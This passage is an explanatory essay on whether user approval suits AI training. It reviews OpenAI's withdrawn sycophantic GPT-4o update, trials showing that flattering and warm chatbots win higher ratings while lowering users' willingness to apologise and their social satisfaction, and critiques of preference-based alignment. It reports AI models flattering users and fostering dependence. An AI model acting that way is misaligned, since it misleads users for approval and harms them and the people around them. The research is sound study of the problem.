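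This is limited evidence against user feedback, because OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored over the weekend after the release, when it realised something was wrong. So feedback probably helped cause the problem and may also have helped expose it. Nobody measured whether the flattered users were worse off, so the episode shows only that what users approved of in a small test could differ from what OpenAI, on reflection, wanted its model to do. Testing whether approval differs from benefit would require following users to see how they fare.

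### Experiments with flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

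Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. A developer who compared the two versions by ratings or by intended return visits would have chosen the flattering one.

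The experiment measured intentions straight after one conversation, not what people did next. The unflattering version also criticised people instead of staying neutral, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. The conflicts were the participants' own and no outside panel had decided who was to blame, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

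A reward model trained only on users' approval also leaves out everyone else the answer affects. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister, she may suffer from it more than he does. His approval could then be a poor guide to whether the chatbot did any good, even if it is a fair guide to his own welfare.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, filled two of these gaps by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

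People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood was no different. One possible reason for the lower satisfaction is that other people seemed worse in comparison with the chatbot. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the flattering one.

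The loss of satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure. Flattery made no clear difference to three of the main measures: how understood people felt by other humans, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how highly they rated themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues had also designed the list of topics so that blind agreement could do harm. The result is a reason to doubt that higher ratings mean greater benefit, but it is not evidence of serious damage.

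In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Many of them therefore seem to have known, up to a point, what they were choosing. They wanted to feel understood, and the flattering chatbot gave them that, but nobody told them it might leave them less satisfied with their friends.

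### Warmth that wears off

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a different attraction, warmth. They altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

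| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0–100) | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation (0–100) | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, average over the month (0–100) | no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | no clear difference |
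| Social health after a month | no clear difference |

More than half of the warmer versions' early advantage disappeared, partly because people tired of the warmth and partly because they grew to like the colder versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overstate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. People also became sadder to see the conversations end and felt less understood. The trial was precise enough to rule out an average difference in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment gained more than that.

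Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. Both rose for 45 per cent of people. For 23 per cent, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one, one more person shows this pattern.

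One result fits the account of attachment less well. At the end, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did, but on average they were no more likely to do so with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. This was the only measure of attachment that required them to give anything up.

Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later reported following its advice. Yet in the long run their well-being improved no more than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Good career advice might take years to help, and a well-being scale might miss the benefit of seeing a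 dentist. But the trial is a reason not to treat the number of people who follow a chatbot's advice as a measure of how much good it does.

Longer studies are rare. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that those who used it for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users completed the second survey. And because users chose the service themselves, those who turned to it may already have been drifting away from their friends.

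### When approval is a good guide

What people approve of can also be good for them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice as more effective and were more willing to seek advice from the models again. They ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so they thought the more flattering model gave better advice. However, the experts only read the advice and did not find out what happened to anyone who followed it.

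A trial of a well-being app called Flourish did measure outcomes. As Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes it, researchers gave some of 486 American students six weeks' access to the app and put the rest on a waiting list. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the app seems to have increased students' calmer positive emotions and protected against a decline in some of the livelier ones. The students knew whether they had the app, which may have affected their answers, but the trial suggests that AI can do people some good when its designers aim directly at well-being.

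Some of the ChatGPT users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) said that validation from the chatbot had helped their mental health. Others lost confidence in their work once they realised that its praise had been automatic.

Hausman and McPherson's two conditions, self-interest and good judgment, help explain these results. A programmer who asks for a working function meets both, since they can run the code before clicking thumbs-up. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly is a poor judge of the answer, because they asked in order to find out. They also have a stake in which answer they get, and a flattering one can change the judgment they use to rate it. Developers can therefore rely on approval more for checkable tasks than for personal advice. But programs can now do much of that checking,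 so developers most need human judgment for questions like personal advice, where it is least reliable.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to stop treating preferences as the goal of alignment altogether. They use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four claims:

1. People act more or less as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
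2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems on that basis.
3. An AI system that serves one person should do as much as it can to satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do as much as it can to satisfy their preferences combined.

Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these, and Russell's proposal that machines should aim only to realise human preferences is close to the last two.

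Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first claim, arguing that people often have no settled ranking to discover. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good, which a single number for each option cannot represent. People also construct preferences from reasons. Two people may prefer the same film to another, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short, and a record of their choices would not show which of them would enjoy a long, beautiful film.

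The usual defence of the second claim is that anyone who can't rank some options can be led into a loss. Suppose a person can't rank job A against job B. They might swap A for B, and then swap B for a version of A with slightly lower pay, leaving them worse off than when they started. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so rationality does not require a complete ranking. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are worth having.

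The third claim fails if preferences change. People get used to what is available to them, including under oppression or addiction, and an AI system that aims to satisfy their preferences may also alter them. The experiment with warm and cold chatbots supports this objection, because a month with a warmer version made people want more AI companionship in future. If a company trained its next model to satisfy that wish, it would be meeting a demand its last model had helped to create. Economists normally take people's tastes as given, and the theory of demand has no way to distinguish this new wish from any other.

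Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the fourth claim, pointing out that labels may not be about welfare at all. If most raters fail to notice a form of antisemitic abuse, counting every rater equally will produce a model that repeats it, so it may be better to rely on raters from the targeted group. They also doubt that any single system could work out and satisfy everybody's preferences, a problem central planners would also face. They expect the attempt to end in a "tyranny of creator values".

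They propose instead that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, much as self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. For a general assistant like ChatGPT, the norm is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps people with hard choices without deciding for them, puts their lasting values ahead of a momentary request when the two conflict, and refuses to harm others. The people affected by a system should negotiate its norms, and everybody should be able to accept the result as reasonable.

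This changes the role of preferences more than it reduces the need for them. A good assistant still has to learn what the user wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence of people's values. Sarch's reply to Hausman and McPherson applies here too. An assistant needs other evidence about a person's values to know when a request is a poor guide to them.

### Who writes the norms?

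A critic can reply that preferences at least come from the public. If developers train a model on norms instead, whoever writes the norms decides how millions of people's assistants behave, and will probably call the result good for those people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that companies would ever build a system that served everyone impartially, because companies answer to investors and governments. The same pressures would affect which norms a company adopts under their own proposal. When the people affected can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that they *would* agree to, but for now the developer usually has to work out what those are. They also call for democratic bodies with authority over AI systems, but such bodies don't yet have that authority.

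But training on preferences also depends on developers' values, so it doesn't give companies the neutral alternative to norms that the critic assumes. Developers write the raters' instructions, decide whose feedback to collect and set the weight of each reward signal. OpenAI decided how much users' momentary approval should count when it added the thumbs data, and it changed that decision when it withdrew the update.

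Developers' values do not always favour the developer, either. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it brings users back. A rule against flattery therefore goes against a company's commercial interest, at least in the short run. A rule that a good assistant should be a warm companion would deserve more suspicion, because it would be good for business whether or not it was good for users.

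A fairer test for paternalism is to tell people what the evidence shows and see whether they still want the flattering version. The 500 people who compared three chatbots did not know which was which or what the three-week trial had found. If most of them changed their minds on learning this, a developer who removed the flattery would be following their informed preferences. Otherwise, the developer would be overruling them and would need a different justification, such as the harm to the sister who never gets an apology. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that future research test warnings of this kind.

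Written norms have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object, whereas few people could find an objectionable value in a reward model's weights. But publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that anyone checks whether the model follows it. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic said that training on written principles had aligned them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

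### What would replace the preference standard?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would still be a preference standard, but people would be asked later. The trials suggest that it would help less than hoped. The warmer versions of Llama were still ahead after twenty conversations, though by less. With flattery, later ratings might even make things worse, because people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one.

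In its second explanation, OpenAI said it placed significant weight on "aligning model values with people's welfare", and that it would add tests for sycophancy and hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it in trials. It also cited its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. At the same time, it planned to let users choose among several default personalities and to collect "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. These aims can conflict, because the choice among the three chatbots suggests that many users will pick a personality that flatters them if the company offers one.

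Developers can also build written principles into training. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers using the principles and rewrites them, and developers then train it on the rewritten versions. When a model also uses the principles to label which answer in a pair is better, the reward model still learns from preferences, but they come from a model's judgment instead of a person's.

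Principles also change what is being judged. Under a principle against flattery, an answer can be bad even if every user likes it, which is impossible when the standard is approval. OpenAI relied on this difference when it withdrew a model that its test users had liked. Pigou criticised people's weak desire to save in much the same way.

A principle still doesn't measure welfare, and OpenAI's promised tests would show whether a model flatters people, but not whether people are better off when it stops. To learn that, a company would have to do as Kirk and colleagues did, giving different people different versions for weeks or months and then asking about their health, friendships and mood as well as about the chatbot. It would also have to decide how much each of these matters, and the people in the trial might not agree.
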